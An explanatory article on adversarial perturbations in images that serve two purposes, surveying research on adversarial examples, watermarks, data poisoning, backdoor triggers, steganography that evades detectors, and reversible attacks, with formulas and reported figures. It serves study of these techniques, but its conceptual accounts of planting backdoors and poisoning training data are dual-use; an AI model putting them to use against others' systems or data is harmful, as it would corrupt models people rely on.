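# Adversarial perturbations with two purposes and separate strengths for each

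## What is a perturbation with two purposes?

A perturbation is a small change made to an image, a recording or another signal, usually meant to go unnoticed. It may make an image classifier give the wrong answer, or it may carry a hidden mark of ownership. A dual-purpose perturbation does two such things at once, and an experimenter can measure each effect separately, for example by checking how often the classifier errs and how much of the hidden mark can be recovered. Both effects usually share one small limit on how much the signal can change without anyone noticing, so the designer has to decide how strong the perturbation should be for each purpose.

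"Perturbation with two purposes" is a description, not an established term. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reversible Unlearnable Examples*, use their title phrase for pictures that hold an ownership mark and also resist use as training data. Zhu, Yu and Gao (2025), in *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks*, call a closely related technique "poisoning-concurrent watermarking". Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks for Good*, surveyed protective uses of perturbations and counted five research communities that had developed largely in isolation, with separate venues and incompatible vocabularies. The names therefore vary, and a search for any single one will probably miss most of the work.

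### Misleading, marking and poisoning

The part that misleads a network comes from work on image classification. In 2014 Szegedy and colleagues reported that for almost any image x there is a faint perturbation δ that changes a neural network's output, even though x + δ looks the same as x to a person. Such an image is called an adversarial example. A common method changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the network's score for a chosen wrong answer. Someone might do this to a portrait before posting it, so that a face recognition service fails to identify its subject. The person posting it usually cannot inspect that service, but a perturbation computed on one network often works on another trained independently.

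A watermark is a hidden signal that a decoder or a key holder can detect or read as a message. *HiDDeN* (Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues, 2018) uses two neural networks to make and read one. The encoder takes a picture and a string of bits and produces a nearly identical picture. The decoder sees only the new picture and tries to recover the bits. A photographer who marks her work this way can still prove ownership after a copy has been cropped or compressed. The usual measure is bit accuracy, the share of message bits that the decoder gets right, and guessing would score 50%. The networks have to be trained to withstand distortion. Bit accuracy under JPEG compression was 50% when they were trained without any distortion, and 85% when they were trained with simulated compression between encoder and decoder.

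Some watermarks carry no message. In the scheme of Zhu, Yu and Gao, an authorised user receives a secret key, a list with one number for each colour value in the image. The detector multiplies each colour value by its number in the key and adds up the products. A high total indicates the mark is present.

Data poisoning acts earlier, on the pictures a model learns from. An availability attack alters them so that any model trained on them performs badly on ordinary images. When the changes are too faint to see, researchers call the altered pictures unlearnable examples. An artist might release drawings in this form to hinder a company that scrapes them for training. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to a small share of the training pictures and gives those pictures a chosen label. The trained model behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger,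 in which case it gives the chosen answer. In the standard example, the trigger is a sticker on a stop sign, and a car's vision system reads clean signs correctly but misreads the one with the sticker.

### Budget and PSNR

A perturbation has to be small, and the most common limit on its size is the budget, written ε, which is the most that any one colour value may change. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so with a budget of 8/255, each value can rise or fall by at most eight levels, about 3% of the full range.

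The budget caps the largest single change but gives no figure for the picture as a whole. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, does. It starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared changes over all colour values, and converts it to decibels:

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE)

If every value moves up or down by exactly eight levels, the MSE is 8² = 64, the ratio 255²/64 is about 1,016, and the PSNR is about 30.1 dB. A higher PSNR means a closer match to the original, and 30.1 dB is the lowest PSNR possible within a budget of 8/255. Halving the budget to 4/255 raises this minimum by 6 dB, to 36.1 dB, and doubling the budget to 16/255 lowers the minimum to 24.0 dB.

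The two measures can give very different results. Changing one value in a hundred by 80 levels and leaving the rest unchanged also gives an MSE of 64 and a PSNR of 30.1 dB. But that change is ten times the 8/255 budget, and a viewer might well see it as speckle.

Real perturbations rarely use their whole budget. Wang and colleagues measured 41.25, 35.54 and 30.74 dB at budgets of 4, 8 and 16 levels, which is five to seven decibels above the corresponding floors, even though their pictures also carried a watermark. Their method is probably part of the reason. They compute a perturbation for each image and then average over all images of the same class, which shrinks the change wherever the individual perturbations differ. Because a budget sets only the maximum change, two designs with the same ε may differ a good deal in how visible they are.

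### Four ways to give each purpose its own strength

The simplest arrangement adds two signals, each with its own budget. If δ_p is the misleading or poisoning signal and δ_w the watermark, the released image is x + δ_p + δ_w, with δ_p limited to ε_p and δ_w to ε_w. Zhu, Yu and Gao analyse this arrangement for a third party who watermarks images that someone else has already poisoned. The two signals can push the same colour value in the same direction, so the total budget is ε_p + ε_w. In their tests with availability attacks, both budgets were 8/255, which gives a total of 16/255 and lowers the PSNR floor from 30.1 to 24.0 dB. The actual PSNR will be higher because the watermark changes only some of the values.

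In the pictures of Wang and colleagues, the two signals split the visible change very unevenly. The watermark, a 64-bit message in a 256 × 256 image, leaves a PSNR of about 48.4 dB by itself, equivalent to a typical change of one level per colour value. The perturbation that makes the pictures unlearnable accounts for nearly all the rest of the visible change. Raising the perturbation's budget from 4 to 16 levels cut the average accuracy of five models trained on the pictures from 6.8% to 1.6%, against 72.8% for models trained on clean ones. The share of message bits read wrongly rose only from 0.16% to 0.32%. The two strengths were therefore nearly independent, but this required a second decoder, which the team trained on pictures carrying both signals. When they stacked an existing watermark and an existing perturbation, the bit error rate in one combination rose from 0.39% to 7.51%. Separate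 budgets limit how far each signal can move a pixel, but they don't prevent one signal from corrupting the other.

A designer who controls both signals can keep their strengths from adding up by placing them on different colour values. Zhu, Yu and Gao reserve some values for the watermark and leave the rest to the poison. No value carries both, so the total budget is the larger of ε_p and ε_w instead of their sum. Two signals of 8/255, for example, still change any value by at most 8/255. However, every value reserved for the watermark is unavailable to the poison, and a small test image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values in total. The designer therefore chooses how many values each signal occupies as well as its amplitude. Zhu, Yu and Gao prove bounds on how many the watermark needs and how many the poison can spare.

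Frequencies can be divided between purposes, just as pixels can. Any image is a mixture of slow variations, such as a sky that darkens towards the top, and fast ones, such as the texture of cloth. *AngelFingerprint* (2026), a watermarking method for image-editing models, puts a fixed filter in front of the watermark reader that lets through only 26 of 64 frequency coefficients, all from the middle of the range. The reader receives nothing outside that band, so training pushes the mark into it. The method has only one purpose, but it shows how to reserve a band, and a misleading signal could in principle use the remaining frequencies. Those are less suitable, because changes at low frequencies are easier to see and get mixed up with the content of the picture, while compression tends to discard high frequencies.

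Training offers a different kind of control. The *HiDDeN* encoder learns by minimising a weighted sum of penalties, or losses:

L = L_message + λ_I · L_image + λ_G · L_detect

The first term grows with errors in the decoded message, the second with the difference between the original and the marked picture, and the third with how easily another network can tell marked pictures from clean ones. The weights λ set the relative importance of these aims. For watermarking, the team used 0.7 for the image term and 0.001 for the detection term. To give the encoder a second purpose, a designer adds another term with its own weight, such as a penalty that falls as a face recogniser's output moves away from the right person. Some encoders that protect face photographs are trained this way.

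A weight controls strength much more loosely than a budget does. It sets how much each aim counts in training relative to the others, and the resulting strength can only be found by measuring it. Zhu, Kaplan and colleagues report a single pair of weights for their watermarking models, yet PSNR in the brightness channel was 44.6 dB for the model trained without distortion and 28.8 dB for one of the two trained to survive JPEG compression. The message needed a stronger signal to survive compression, so the encoder changed the image more visibly.

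The remaining way uses one pattern at two strengths and at two times. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh et al., 2026) studies a backdoor trigger with a fixed shape v. The attacker adds αv to the poisoned training images, and later adds α_test·v to an image to set off the backdoor. The test strength has a practical limit, such as how large a sticker can be on a road sign without attracting attention. The attacker can choose the training strength α freely, and the best value need not equal the test strength or be the largest one available. The two strengths don't share a budget, because no single image has to carry both. They are linked through the model, which is trained on the trigger at one strength and attacked with it at the other. Of the four ways, this fits the idea of two purposes most loosely, since planting a backdoor and setting it off serve the same end, but the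 two strengths are fully separate.

### A logo that misleads

The well-known method *Adv-watermark* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2020) lacks a second adjustable purpose, although it sounds like a dual-purpose perturbation. It places a visible logo or a line of text on a photograph and searches for the position and transparency that make a classifier go wrong. The search needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It tries many placements, keeps those that most reduce the probability of the correct label, and recombines them. On 1,000 photographs, university logos covering about four-ninths of the picture fooled five classifiers 97% of the time on average, compared with 69% for logos covering a sixteenth.

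These changes are large relative to the budget. The search allowed logo opacities from 100 to 200 on a scale of 255, so a black logo pixel darkens a white background by at least 100 levels. The disguise works because people are used to logos on photographs and do not suspect them.

Adv-watermark is an attack that uses a visible logo as its perturbation, though Jia and colleagues claim that the logo also serves a second purpose by showing viewers who owns the picture. A visible notice is a real form of copyright protection, but the experiments don't test how well this one works. The two purposes can't be given separate strengths, because the same position and transparency that mislead the classifier also determine how the notice looks. The method also has no decoder to recover a message, so Wang and colleagues could report a PSNR for it in their comparison (28.44 dB) but no bit error rate.

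### Who uses such designs

The most obvious users of a perturbation with two purposes are people who publish photographs. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues consider a portrait that its owner has posted online. A recognition service may index the face, a scraper may add the picture to a training set, and the owner may later need to prove where a circulating copy came from. The first two problems call for a signal that makes an unwanted system fail, and the last calls for a signal that a verifier can confirm. The survey assigns these needs to different families of methods, whereas a dual-purpose design tries to meet both with one alteration. The owner has to get the alteration right before posting the picture, because other people can then compress it, edit it or deliberately try to remove the alteration.

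Owners of datasets have a similar problem on a larger scale. Zhu, Yu and Gao describe a company that publishes dashcam footage for research but does not want unlicensed firms to train on it. The company poisons and watermarks every frame. A licensed laboratory receives a key, uses it to confirm that the files are the protected ones, and then removes the poison. An unlicensed user has the same files but cannot train a good model on them. The watermark is a notice to honest users that the data would harm their models unless they removed the poison. Wang and colleagues instead consider a scenario in which somebody steals the means of removing the perturbation and redistributes the cleaned pictures, so the watermark has to be readable both before and after the perturbation is removed.

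Attackers use the same mathematics without the owner's consent. To plant a backdoor, an attacker must slip altered pictures into training data that other people collect, often from the open web, and later show the trigger to the finished model. The pictures must pass any inspection by the developers, and the trigger sticker must look like an ordinary one.

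## Why can one small change both mislead a network and carry a message?

A barely visible change to a photograph can make a classifier mislabel it or let a decoder recover a hidden picture. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) proposed that both effects have the same cause. The classifier and the decoder are both neural networks, and they argue that such networks respond strongly to high-frequency content, such as fine texture, whereas people mostly notice broad areas of light and dark. A pattern that people barely see can therefore affect a network strongly, so the same pattern can push a classifier towards a wrong answer and carry a message that a decoder can read.

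The explanation concerns universal perturbations. Attackers usually compute a separate perturbation for each image, but a universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a classifier on most images. Surprisingly, the pattern dominates the network's response, even though it is a far weaker signal than the photograph and was not fitted to it. In the later layers of VGG19, a standard image classifier, the response to the photograph and pattern together had a cosine similarity of about 0.75 with the response to the pattern alone (1 would mean that the two responses point in the same direction). For perturbations computed for one image, the similarity stayed near 0.

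### Evidence that networks favour high frequencies

To compare images by frequency, Zhang and colleagues needed a single number. A Fourier transform gives the strength of each frequency in a picture. Natural photographs have most of their energy at low and moderate frequencies. The team took the entropy of the transformed picture z:

E(z) = −Σᵢ Σⱼ P(z(i,j)) · log P(z(i,j))

Here i and j index the elements of z, and P(z(i,j)) is the probability of each element. Entropy is low when a few elements hold nearly all the energy and high when the energy is widely spread, so a photograph of a plain white washbasin would score low and one of a peacock's feathers high. The formula needs no cut-off between low and high frequencies, but it measures spread directly and frequency only indirectly. Perfectly regular fine stripes, for example, would score low even though all their energy is at one high frequency.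 This matters less for ordinary photographs, because their energy is concentrated at low frequencies and can only spread to higher ones.

The best evidence comes from hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. People see the first photograph, while VGG19 tends to name the second. With one cut-off, the network recognised 16.1% of the low-frequency pictures and 23.1% of the high-frequency pictures when they were shown separately. For the hybrids, it gave the high-frequency picture's label 16.0% of the time and the low-frequency picture's label 0.9% of the time. Other cut-offs gave an even wider gap, but the comparison was less fair because the network could hardly recognise the low-frequency pictures on their own.

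The experiment defines "high" frequencies broadly. The low-frequency picture keeps only a central square of the Fourier transform, 24 elements wide. VGG19 normally takes images of 224 × 224 pixels, so the square covers about 1% of the elements. Everything else counts as high, including outlines and coarse texture that anyone can see. The result therefore supports a preference for detail over broad shapes, but it doesn't show that networks depend on the very finest detail.

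Filtering the perturbation itself supports the same conclusion. A universal perturbation against VGG19 fooled the network on 94.4% of images, and still fooled it on 90.1% after the team removed a much larger block of low frequencies. The filtered version was also much harder to see. When the team instead forced the pattern to be smooth, the attack became much weaker.

A comparison of ImageNet's 1,000 classes is harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues ranked the classes by attack success, error in recovering a hidden picture, and entropy. Cosine similarity was 0.74 between the attack and hiding rankings, 0.68 between attack and entropy, and 0.77 between hiding and entropy. The team interpreted these figures as high correlations, which is justified only if the average rank was subtracted before computing the similarity, so that unrelated rankings would score about 0. Without that step, two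 unrelated rankings numbered from 1 to 1,000 have an average cosine similarity of 0.75, because every rank is positive.

### Hiding one picture in another

The explanation of how a small change can carry a message draws on universal deep hiding, an earlier design by the same team. In *UDH*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) trained an encoder that receives only a secret picture S and turns it into a faint pattern Sₑ. Adding this pattern to an unrelated photograph C, called the cover, gives C′ = C + Sₑ. A decoder trained together with the encoder produces an approximation S′ of the secret from C′ alone. In older methods the encoder also received the cover, so nobody could examine the hidden signal separately.

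On average, the pattern changed each colour value of the cover by 2.35 levels out of 255, and the recovered secret differed from the original by 3.56 levels. The error was 1.98 when the decoder received the pattern without any cover, so the cover is a fairly mild disturbance. The pattern is a fine, repetitive texture, even where the secret picture is smooth.

A small experiment in the 2021 paper suggests why. Zhang and colleagues fixed the encoder so that it only divided the secret picture by ten, and trained just the decoder. The decoder could restore the secret from this faint copy alone, but not after the copy was added to a cover picture. Both pictures consisted mainly of low frequencies, so the decoder could not separate them. When the encoder is trained too, it moves the secret to high frequencies, where most photographs contain little.

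If that is right, fine noise in the cover should damage the message and a smooth change should not. The test results support this. Brightening the marked image by 50 levels left the error in the recovered picture at 3.5, but random noise of up to 10 levels in the cover raised it to 10.6, and noise of up to 50 levels to 52.3. JPEG compression, which mainly discards high frequencies, raised the error to 57.0. Training the networks on compressed images reduced it to 19.2, which suggests that the encoder can move part of the message out of the frequencies that JPEG discards, though recovery is still much worse than without compression.

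Wang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Perturbation-based Secret Key-Controlled Data Hiding*, hid several pictures in one universal pattern, and each recipient uses a different key to recover a different picture. On ImageNet photographs, raising the budget from 6 to 12 levels improved the PSNR of the recovered pictures from about 33 to 38.5 dB with one set of keys and from 35 to 40 dB with another, but lowered the PSNR of the covers from 39.8 to 33.9 dB. The pattern is designed only to carry data, not to mislead a classifier.

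### The Universal Secret Adversarial Perturbation

Zhang and colleagues added the attack to universal deep hiding and called the result a Universal Secret Adversarial Perturbation. The encoder again turns a secret picture S into a pattern, here written Sₚ, and adds it to a randomly chosen cover. The marked image C′ then goes to two networks. One is the decoder, which tries to recover the secret, and the other is the classifier M, which the pattern is meant to fool. Training minimises a single loss:

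L = ‖Sₚ‖ + β · ‖S − S′‖ + γ · NCE(M(C′), y)

The first term keeps the pattern small, and the second penalises differences between the secret and the recovered picture. NCE is negative cross-entropy. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for a classifier, rises as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label y. Because NCE reverses the sign, the encoder lowers L by making the classifier wrong.

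The team set β to 0.75 and γ to 0.001. The terms have different units and sizes, so the small γ doesn't mean that the attack counts for little. The two purposes shared a hard budget of 10/255 for the whole pattern. In one example, the classifier labelled a photograph of a military uniform "spider web", and the decoder recovered the secret picture from the same file.

| Classifier | Images fooled, attack only | Images fooled, attack and hidden picture | Error in recovered picture (levels) |
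|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.4% | 93.8% | 13.6 |
| GoogleNet | 86.0% | 85.0% | 8.9 |
| VGG16 | 92.6% | 92.7% | 14.2 |
| VGG19 | 94.4% | 95.8% | 11.1 |
| ResNet152 | 86.7% | 90.3% | 11.9 |

Adding the message barely affected the attack. The average success rate was 91.5% with a hidden picture and 90.8% without one. The small rise is probably because the attack-only version adjusts the pattern directly, without an encoder. The attack did make the recovered picture less accurate. Its error was 3.5 levels without an attack, and the errors in the table are two and a half to four times as large.

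An error of 14 levels will blur fine detail in a photograph, but it should do little harm to a barcode of black and white squares, because the decoder only has to tell 0 from 255. In universal deep hiding without an attack, the decoder recovered a 256-bit barcode without error from an undistorted image, and recovered 91.5% of the bits correctly after strong JPEG compression. The 2021 paper reports results only for hidden pictures and one setting of the weights, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a designer could regain by weakening the attack.

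### Where the frequency explanation stops

In 2019, Yin and colleagues had already concluded that adversarial examples are not strictly a high-frequency phenomenon, and other teams had built effective attacks from low frequencies alone. Zhang and colleagues cite this work and reply that it mainly concerns perturbations computed for one image, whereas their claim is about universal ones. The reply is reasonable, but it narrows the explanation considerably, because many practical designs compute a perturbation for each image.

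Yin and colleagues also trained networks on pictures blurred into soft patches of colour, and these networks still classified accurately, so a network can evidently learn to use low frequencies when nothing else is available. Reliance on fine detail therefore seems to depend partly on the training data, and a classifier trained differently could be less vulnerable to a fine-grained pattern.

Hidden messages don't need the highest frequencies, which hold the finest detail, either, since the watermark reader in *AngelFingerprint* receives only middle frequencies. This fits the hybrid-image test's broad sense of "high", which includes middle frequencies. An explanation based on frequency can't extend to watermarked adversarial text, because words have no pixel frequencies.

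High frequencies are therefore convenient for a universal pattern that must both mislead a network and carry a message. Methods that fit the change to each image can combine the two in other ways.

### A message spelled out in wrong answers

The Universal Secret Adversarial Perturbation requires a second network to decode its message. *Adversarial Embedding* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2019) doesn't, because the classifier's wrong prediction is the message. Each class stands for a digit. The sender perturbs an image until the classifier outputs the class for the digit she wants to send, and the recipient runs the same classifier on the image to recover the digit.

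CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes, usually numbered from 0 to 9: airplane, car, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Ghamizi and colleagues encode the word "hello" as 29234652, so the sender needs eight pictures, which can show anything. She perturbs the first until the classifier labels it "bird" (2) and the second until it is labeled "truck" (9). The other six become bird, cat, deer, frog, dog and bird. The pictures have to arrive in the right order so that the recipient can read off the eight digits and turn them back into "hello".

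A choice among ten classes could carry log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, which the team rounds down to three. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, so that is about one bit per thousand values, far less than methods that hide a whole picture can carry. The attack reached the intended class in 99% of 15,400 attempts.

To fit more data into each image, Ghamizi and colleagues control the order of the classifier's most probable classes, not only the top one. Ranking two of ten classes gives 90 possible pairs, and the team estimates an average of 5.7 bits per image. Success falls quickly as the ranking gets longer. The attack worked on 8 of 1,000 images with seven ranked classes and never worked with eight or more. The paper's headline capacity of 10 bits per pixel is theoretical. It comes from calculating how many images a message would need with a 10,000-class model, but the team tested whether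 the attack could produce long rankings only on the ten-class model.

To test JPEG compression, the team generated 100 classifiers and measured how often each gave the same answer before and after compression. The best kept up to 100% of its answers at JPEG quality 90, 95% at quality 75 and 72% at quality 50. Reporting the best one is defensible because a sender can choose a robust classifier in advance, but a classifier picked for other reasons may do much worse. The percentages are for single digits. Without error correction, and if errors are independent, all eight digits of "hello" arrive intact about 66% of the time at quality 75 and 7% at quality 50.

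The classifier serves as the secret key, so the method works best when the perturbation does not carry over to other networks. A network with the same architecture, trained with different parameters, recovered 23.7% of the digits, and a different architecture recovered 12.2%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. Someone protecting a portrait from an unknown recognition service needs a perturbation that does carry over. The sender also cannot give the two purposes separate strengths, because the wrong answer is itself the message.

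### Hiding data from a detector

In steganography, the practice of concealing that a message exists, a change to an image has to both carry the message and mislead the detector that looks for such changes. Adding an ordinary adversarial perturbation to the finished image could fool the detector but might scramble the message. Tang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *CNN Based Adversarial Embedding with Minimum Alteration for Image Steganography*, avoid this by choosing message-carrying changes that also mislead the detector. They call their technique adversarial embedding, as Ghamizi and colleagues do, but the two techniques work quite differently.

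A JPEG file stores numbers called coefficients, which describe the frequencies in each small block of the picture. Steganography hides a message by changing some of them by one, up or down. Each possible change has a score for how suspicious it would look, and a coding method finds a set of changes that encodes the message with a low total score. Normally, raising a coefficient has the same score as lowering it.

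Tang and colleagues randomly divide the coefficients into a common group and an adjustable group, each carrying part of the message. They first fill the common group in the usual way. For each adjustable coefficient, they then find the direction of change that would make the detector more likely to call the image clean. They halve the penalty for moving in that direction and double the penalty for moving in the other. The coding method still encodes the message, but its changes are now more likely to mislead the detector. The recipient decodes both groups in the same way and doesn't need to know which coefficients were adjustable.

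A coefficient that is equally likely to go up or down conveys information through its direction. Steering it to mislead the network makes one direction more likely, so the direction conveys less information and the sender has to change more coefficients to fit the same message. *CNN-based Steganalysis and Parametric Adversarial Embedding* (2019), a follow-up, describes the same trade-off. The share of adjustable coefficients sets the strength of the attack, and steering all of them in fixed directions would leave less space for the message and increase distortion.

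Tang and colleagues therefore start with no adjustable coefficients and raise their share in steps of 10% until the detector accepts the image. At a message length of 0.4 bits per non-zero coefficient, about 90% of images needed a share of 30% or less. The rate of changed coefficients rose only from 8.80% to 8.95%.

They also tried fixed shares with the same message length. In the table below, total error is the average of the detector's missed-message rate and false-alarm rate, so random guessing gives 50%.

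| Adjustable coefficients | Messages missed by original detector | Total error of retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| 10% of each image | 49.2% | 23.3% |
| 30% of each image | 87.0% | 22.8% |
| 50% of each image | 96.2% | 18.7% |
| As few as each image needs | 99.6% | 25.8% |

Among the fixed shares, a larger one always works better against the original detector. Against a detector retrained on the altered images, a share of 50% brings no benefit, probably because so much adjustment leaves traces of its own. Adjusting as few coefficients as possible works best against both detectors, but the advantage against the retrained one is modest. When sender and detector took turns adapting over five rounds, whichever adapted last had a large advantage.

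### Attacks that carry their own undo data

Someone who uploads perturbed photographs to keep a classifier from recognising them may later want the originals back. In *Reversible Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2018) make the altered image carry the data needed to restore the original. They compute an ordinary adversarial image, record how it differs from the original (the perturbation), and hide this record in the adversarial image with reversible data hiding, a technique whose own changes can be undone exactly. Extracting the record also restores the adversarial image, and the owner then subtracts the perturbation to get the original.

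Embedding the hidden record also changes the image, which can make the attack fail. On 10,000 photographs, a minimal attack called C&W fooled the VGG-16 classifier 99.4% of the time before Liu and colleagues embedded the record and 95.8% afterwards. For DeepFool, which alters an image just enough to change the classifier's answer, the rate fell from 98.8% to 84.2%.

Stronger attacks are harder to reverse this way, because a larger perturbation generally takes more data to describe. *Reversible Adversarial Attack based on Reversible Image Transformation* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a giant panda photograph altered by the C&W attack at a high confidence setting, which pushes the image well past the point where the network's answer changes. The record of the perturbation took 316,311 bits, but the image had room for only 114,986, so this method could not recover the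 original.

Yin and colleagues reduce the dependence on attack strength by disguising the original image as its adversarial version. They cut both images into small blocks and pair each original block with an adversarial block of similar contrast. They then shift the original block's brightness to match its partner and rotate it to whichever of four orientations matches best. The result looks like the adversarial image but is made of the original's blocks. The owner needs the pairings, shifts and rotations to recover the original. The amount of this data depends mostly on the number of blocks and much less on the size of the perturbation. For the panda image it came to 105,966 bits, which is small enough to fit in the disguised image.

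The team compared the two methods on the Inception v3 classifier, using 5,000 photographs. The rows are ordered from the faintest perturbation to the strongest, and each cell gives attack success and PSNR relative to the original photograph. IFGSM is an attack with a fixed budget.

| Attack | Before hiding restoration data | Liu and colleagues | Yin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 98.4%, 51.0 dB | 84.2%, 40.2 dB | 54.7%, 34.4 dB |
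| C&W, confidence 50 | 100.0%, 44.7 dB | 52.7%, 26.2 dB | 81.0%, 33.6 dB |
| C&W, confidence 100 | 100.0%, 38.8 dB | 55.0%, 22.6 dB | 94.8%, 32.1 dB |
| IFGSM, smaller budget | 73.8%, 37.7 dB | 35.2%, 22.6 dB | 70.8%, 30.8 dB |
| IFGSM, larger budget | 95.3%, 32.3 dB | 81.0%, 21.9 dB | 94.6%, 27.6 dB |

In every row, the restoration data does more visible damage than the attack. With the older method, it lowers PSNR by 10 to 19 dB. The block method performs better on all the stronger attacks but worse on DeepFool. DeepFool's perturbation is faint, so it takes little data to record, and the fixed amount of block data easily disrupts it. Yin and colleagues suggest strengthening the attack so that it survives the embedding. This improves success rates, but at the larger IFGSM budget the PSNR drops below 30 dB, the level at which they expect people to notice distortion.

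Exact restoration also requires the file to arrive unchanged. Liu and colleagues propose the method for photographs on social networks and cloud storage, but social networks often recompress uploads, and even light compression would probably corrupt the hidden record. The attack might survive such compression while the owner loses the ability to restore the original.

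## How can strength be divided between an attack and a watermark?

The watermark in a poisoned image can be added on top of the poison or placed on separate colour values. Zhu and colleagues worked out how long the watermark has to be in each case and tested both arrangements on four attacks. Adding it on top mostly preserves the poison but can double the largest change to a colour value. If it is on separate values, it has to be short enough to leave room for the poison.

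### Why poison and mark the same data?

Artists, like the dashcam company described earlier, have a reason to poison their own data. Nightshade and Glaze, two tools from the University of Chicago, alter artists' pictures to protect them from image generators. But the poison harms honest users as much as thieves, so an owner who doesn't warn honest users risks a dispute.

Programs that detect poisoned data differ from one attack to another and rely on heuristics, so they can't prove that an owner disclosed the poison. The owner can instead add a watermark to any poison and calculate in advance how reliable detection will be.

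Zhu and colleagues suggest changing the licensed users' key every month. But the watermark is built from the key, so the owner would presumably have to mark and publish the images again each time. They also suggest that the owner use a second secret key to compute an authentication tag for each genuine file, because anyone who obtains the users' key can forge the same watermark on other pictures.

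### How the key finds the watermark

In the scheme introduced earlier, the key k has one random entry, +1 or −1, for each of the d colour values in an image, and the detector calculates this score:

score(x) = k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + k_d·x_d

To mark an image, the owner chooses q of its colour values and moves each by ε_w, up where the key has +1 and down where it has −1. Each change raises the score by ε_w, so the whole watermark adds q·ε_w.

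Suppose an image has only four colour values, 0.8, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the key is +1, −1, −1, +1. The score is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.1. With ε_w = 0.06, the marked values are 0.86, 0.44, 0.54 and 0.46, and the score is 0.34. The gain is 0.24, or four times 0.06.

An unmarked image can also score high by chance, so the gain has to exceed this random variation. The signs in the key are random, so most of the sum cancels, and the remainder grows only as the square root of d. The watermark's contributions never cancel, so they grow in proportion to q. A long enough watermark can therefore be detected even if each change is too faint to see.

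Zhu and colleagues put this into numbers with a standard inequality for sums of random terms. The chance that an unmarked image scores α or more is at most e^(−2α²/d). If the owner accepts an error probability of ω, then

α = √((d/2) · ln(1/ω))

An unmarked image then scores below α, and a marked one above q·ε_w − α, each with probability at least 1 − ω. The marked image is sure to score higher in these cases if q·ε_w is at least 2α, which means

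q > (1/ε_w) · √(2d · ln(1/ω))

The proof wrongly assumes that changing one key entry can alter the score by at most 1. For a colour value of 1, switching the entry from +1 to −1 alters the score by 2. Correcting this alone would double the required length, but subtracting 0.5 from every colour value before scoring avoids the increase, because each term then lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The subtraction shifts all scores under the same key equally, so it can't change which of two images scores higher. The stated length is therefore still enough to rank a marked image above an unmarked one, although the detector needs a different threshold.

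### On top of the poison or on separate values

The condition above applies when a third party adds the watermark to an image that is already poisoned. Zhu and colleagues call this post-poisoning watermarking. The key covers all d colour values, so the score includes random variation from the whole image. The poison adds little to this variation because its maker did not know the key.

In poisoning-concurrent watermarking, one person makes both signals, so she can keep the poison off the q marked values and set the key to zero everywhere else. The random variation then comes from q values instead of d. Replacing d with q in the formula for α turns the condition q·ε_w > 2α into

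q > (2/ε_w²) · ln(1/ω)

Both conditions assume a new key for every image, which is impractical for a large dataset. Zhu and colleagues therefore also analyse a universal watermark, which uses one pattern and key for all images. The conditions have the same form, but the constants are larger because they require a clear gap between the two groups of scores. They also hold for only most of the images. If ω is 0.05, they cover 90% when the watermark is added on top of the attack and 95% when the two change separate values.

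The table gives the required lengths for CIFAR-10 pictures (d = 3,072) with ω = 0.05 and both budgets at 16/255.

| | On top of the poison | On separate values |
|---|---|---|
| Largest total change | ε_p + ε_w | larger of ε_p and ε_w |
| In this example | 32/255 | 16/255 |
| Values covered by the key | all d | the q marked values |
| Length with one key per image | (1/ε_w) · √(2d · ln(1/ω)) | (2/ε_w²) · ln(1/ω) |
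| In this example | 2,162 | 1,522 |
| Length with one key for all images | (2/ε_w) · √(2d · ln(1/ω)) | (9/(2ε_w²)) · ln(1/ω) |
| In this example | 4,324 | 3,424 |

For the watermark on top, α is 67.8, so the watermark has to add at least 135.7 to the score. Each marked value adds 16/255, or about 0.063, so the watermark needs about 2,162 of them.

Both lengths for a single key exceed 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, so no watermark on such a picture can satisfy them. At a budget of 8/255, even the lengths for one key per image no longer fit, because halving ε_w doubles the length for a watermark on top to 4,324 and quadruples it for separate values to 6,088. These lengths guarantee detection, but a shorter watermark may also work, and Zhu and colleagues leave the minimum length as an open question.

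Another weakness of the proof for a single key is that it treats detection failures on different images as independent, even though all the images share the key. If the key happens to match a feature common to many images, detection could fail on many of them at once. An owner can guard against this by testing the key on her own images and drawing another if necessary.

### Why much shorter watermarks work

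The theorems have to cover every possible image, but real collections vary much less. Across CIFAR-10, colour values have a standard deviation of about 0.25. With a typical random key, the scores of unmarked pictures therefore have a standard deviation of about 0.25 × √3,072, or 14, and the difference between two pictures' scores has a standard deviation of about 20. A watermark on 500 values at 16/255 adds 31 to the score, so a marked picture should score higher than an unmarked one roughly 95% of the time.

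This percentage is the AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen marked picture a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Zhu and colleagues measured 0.951 and 0.922 for 500-value watermarks on top of two backdoor attacks, close to the rough estimate. When the key covers only the 500 marked values, the standard deviation of the difference falls from about 20 to 8, so detection should be almost perfect, and the measured values were 0.997 and 0.999.

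Detection is therefore better on separate values mainly because the key is shorter. Even when the watermark is added on top of the poison, a third party could use a key that is zero outside the marked values, and should detect the watermark about as well. Zhu and colleagues don't test this combination, but if it works, the main drawback of adding the watermark on top is the larger change to the image.

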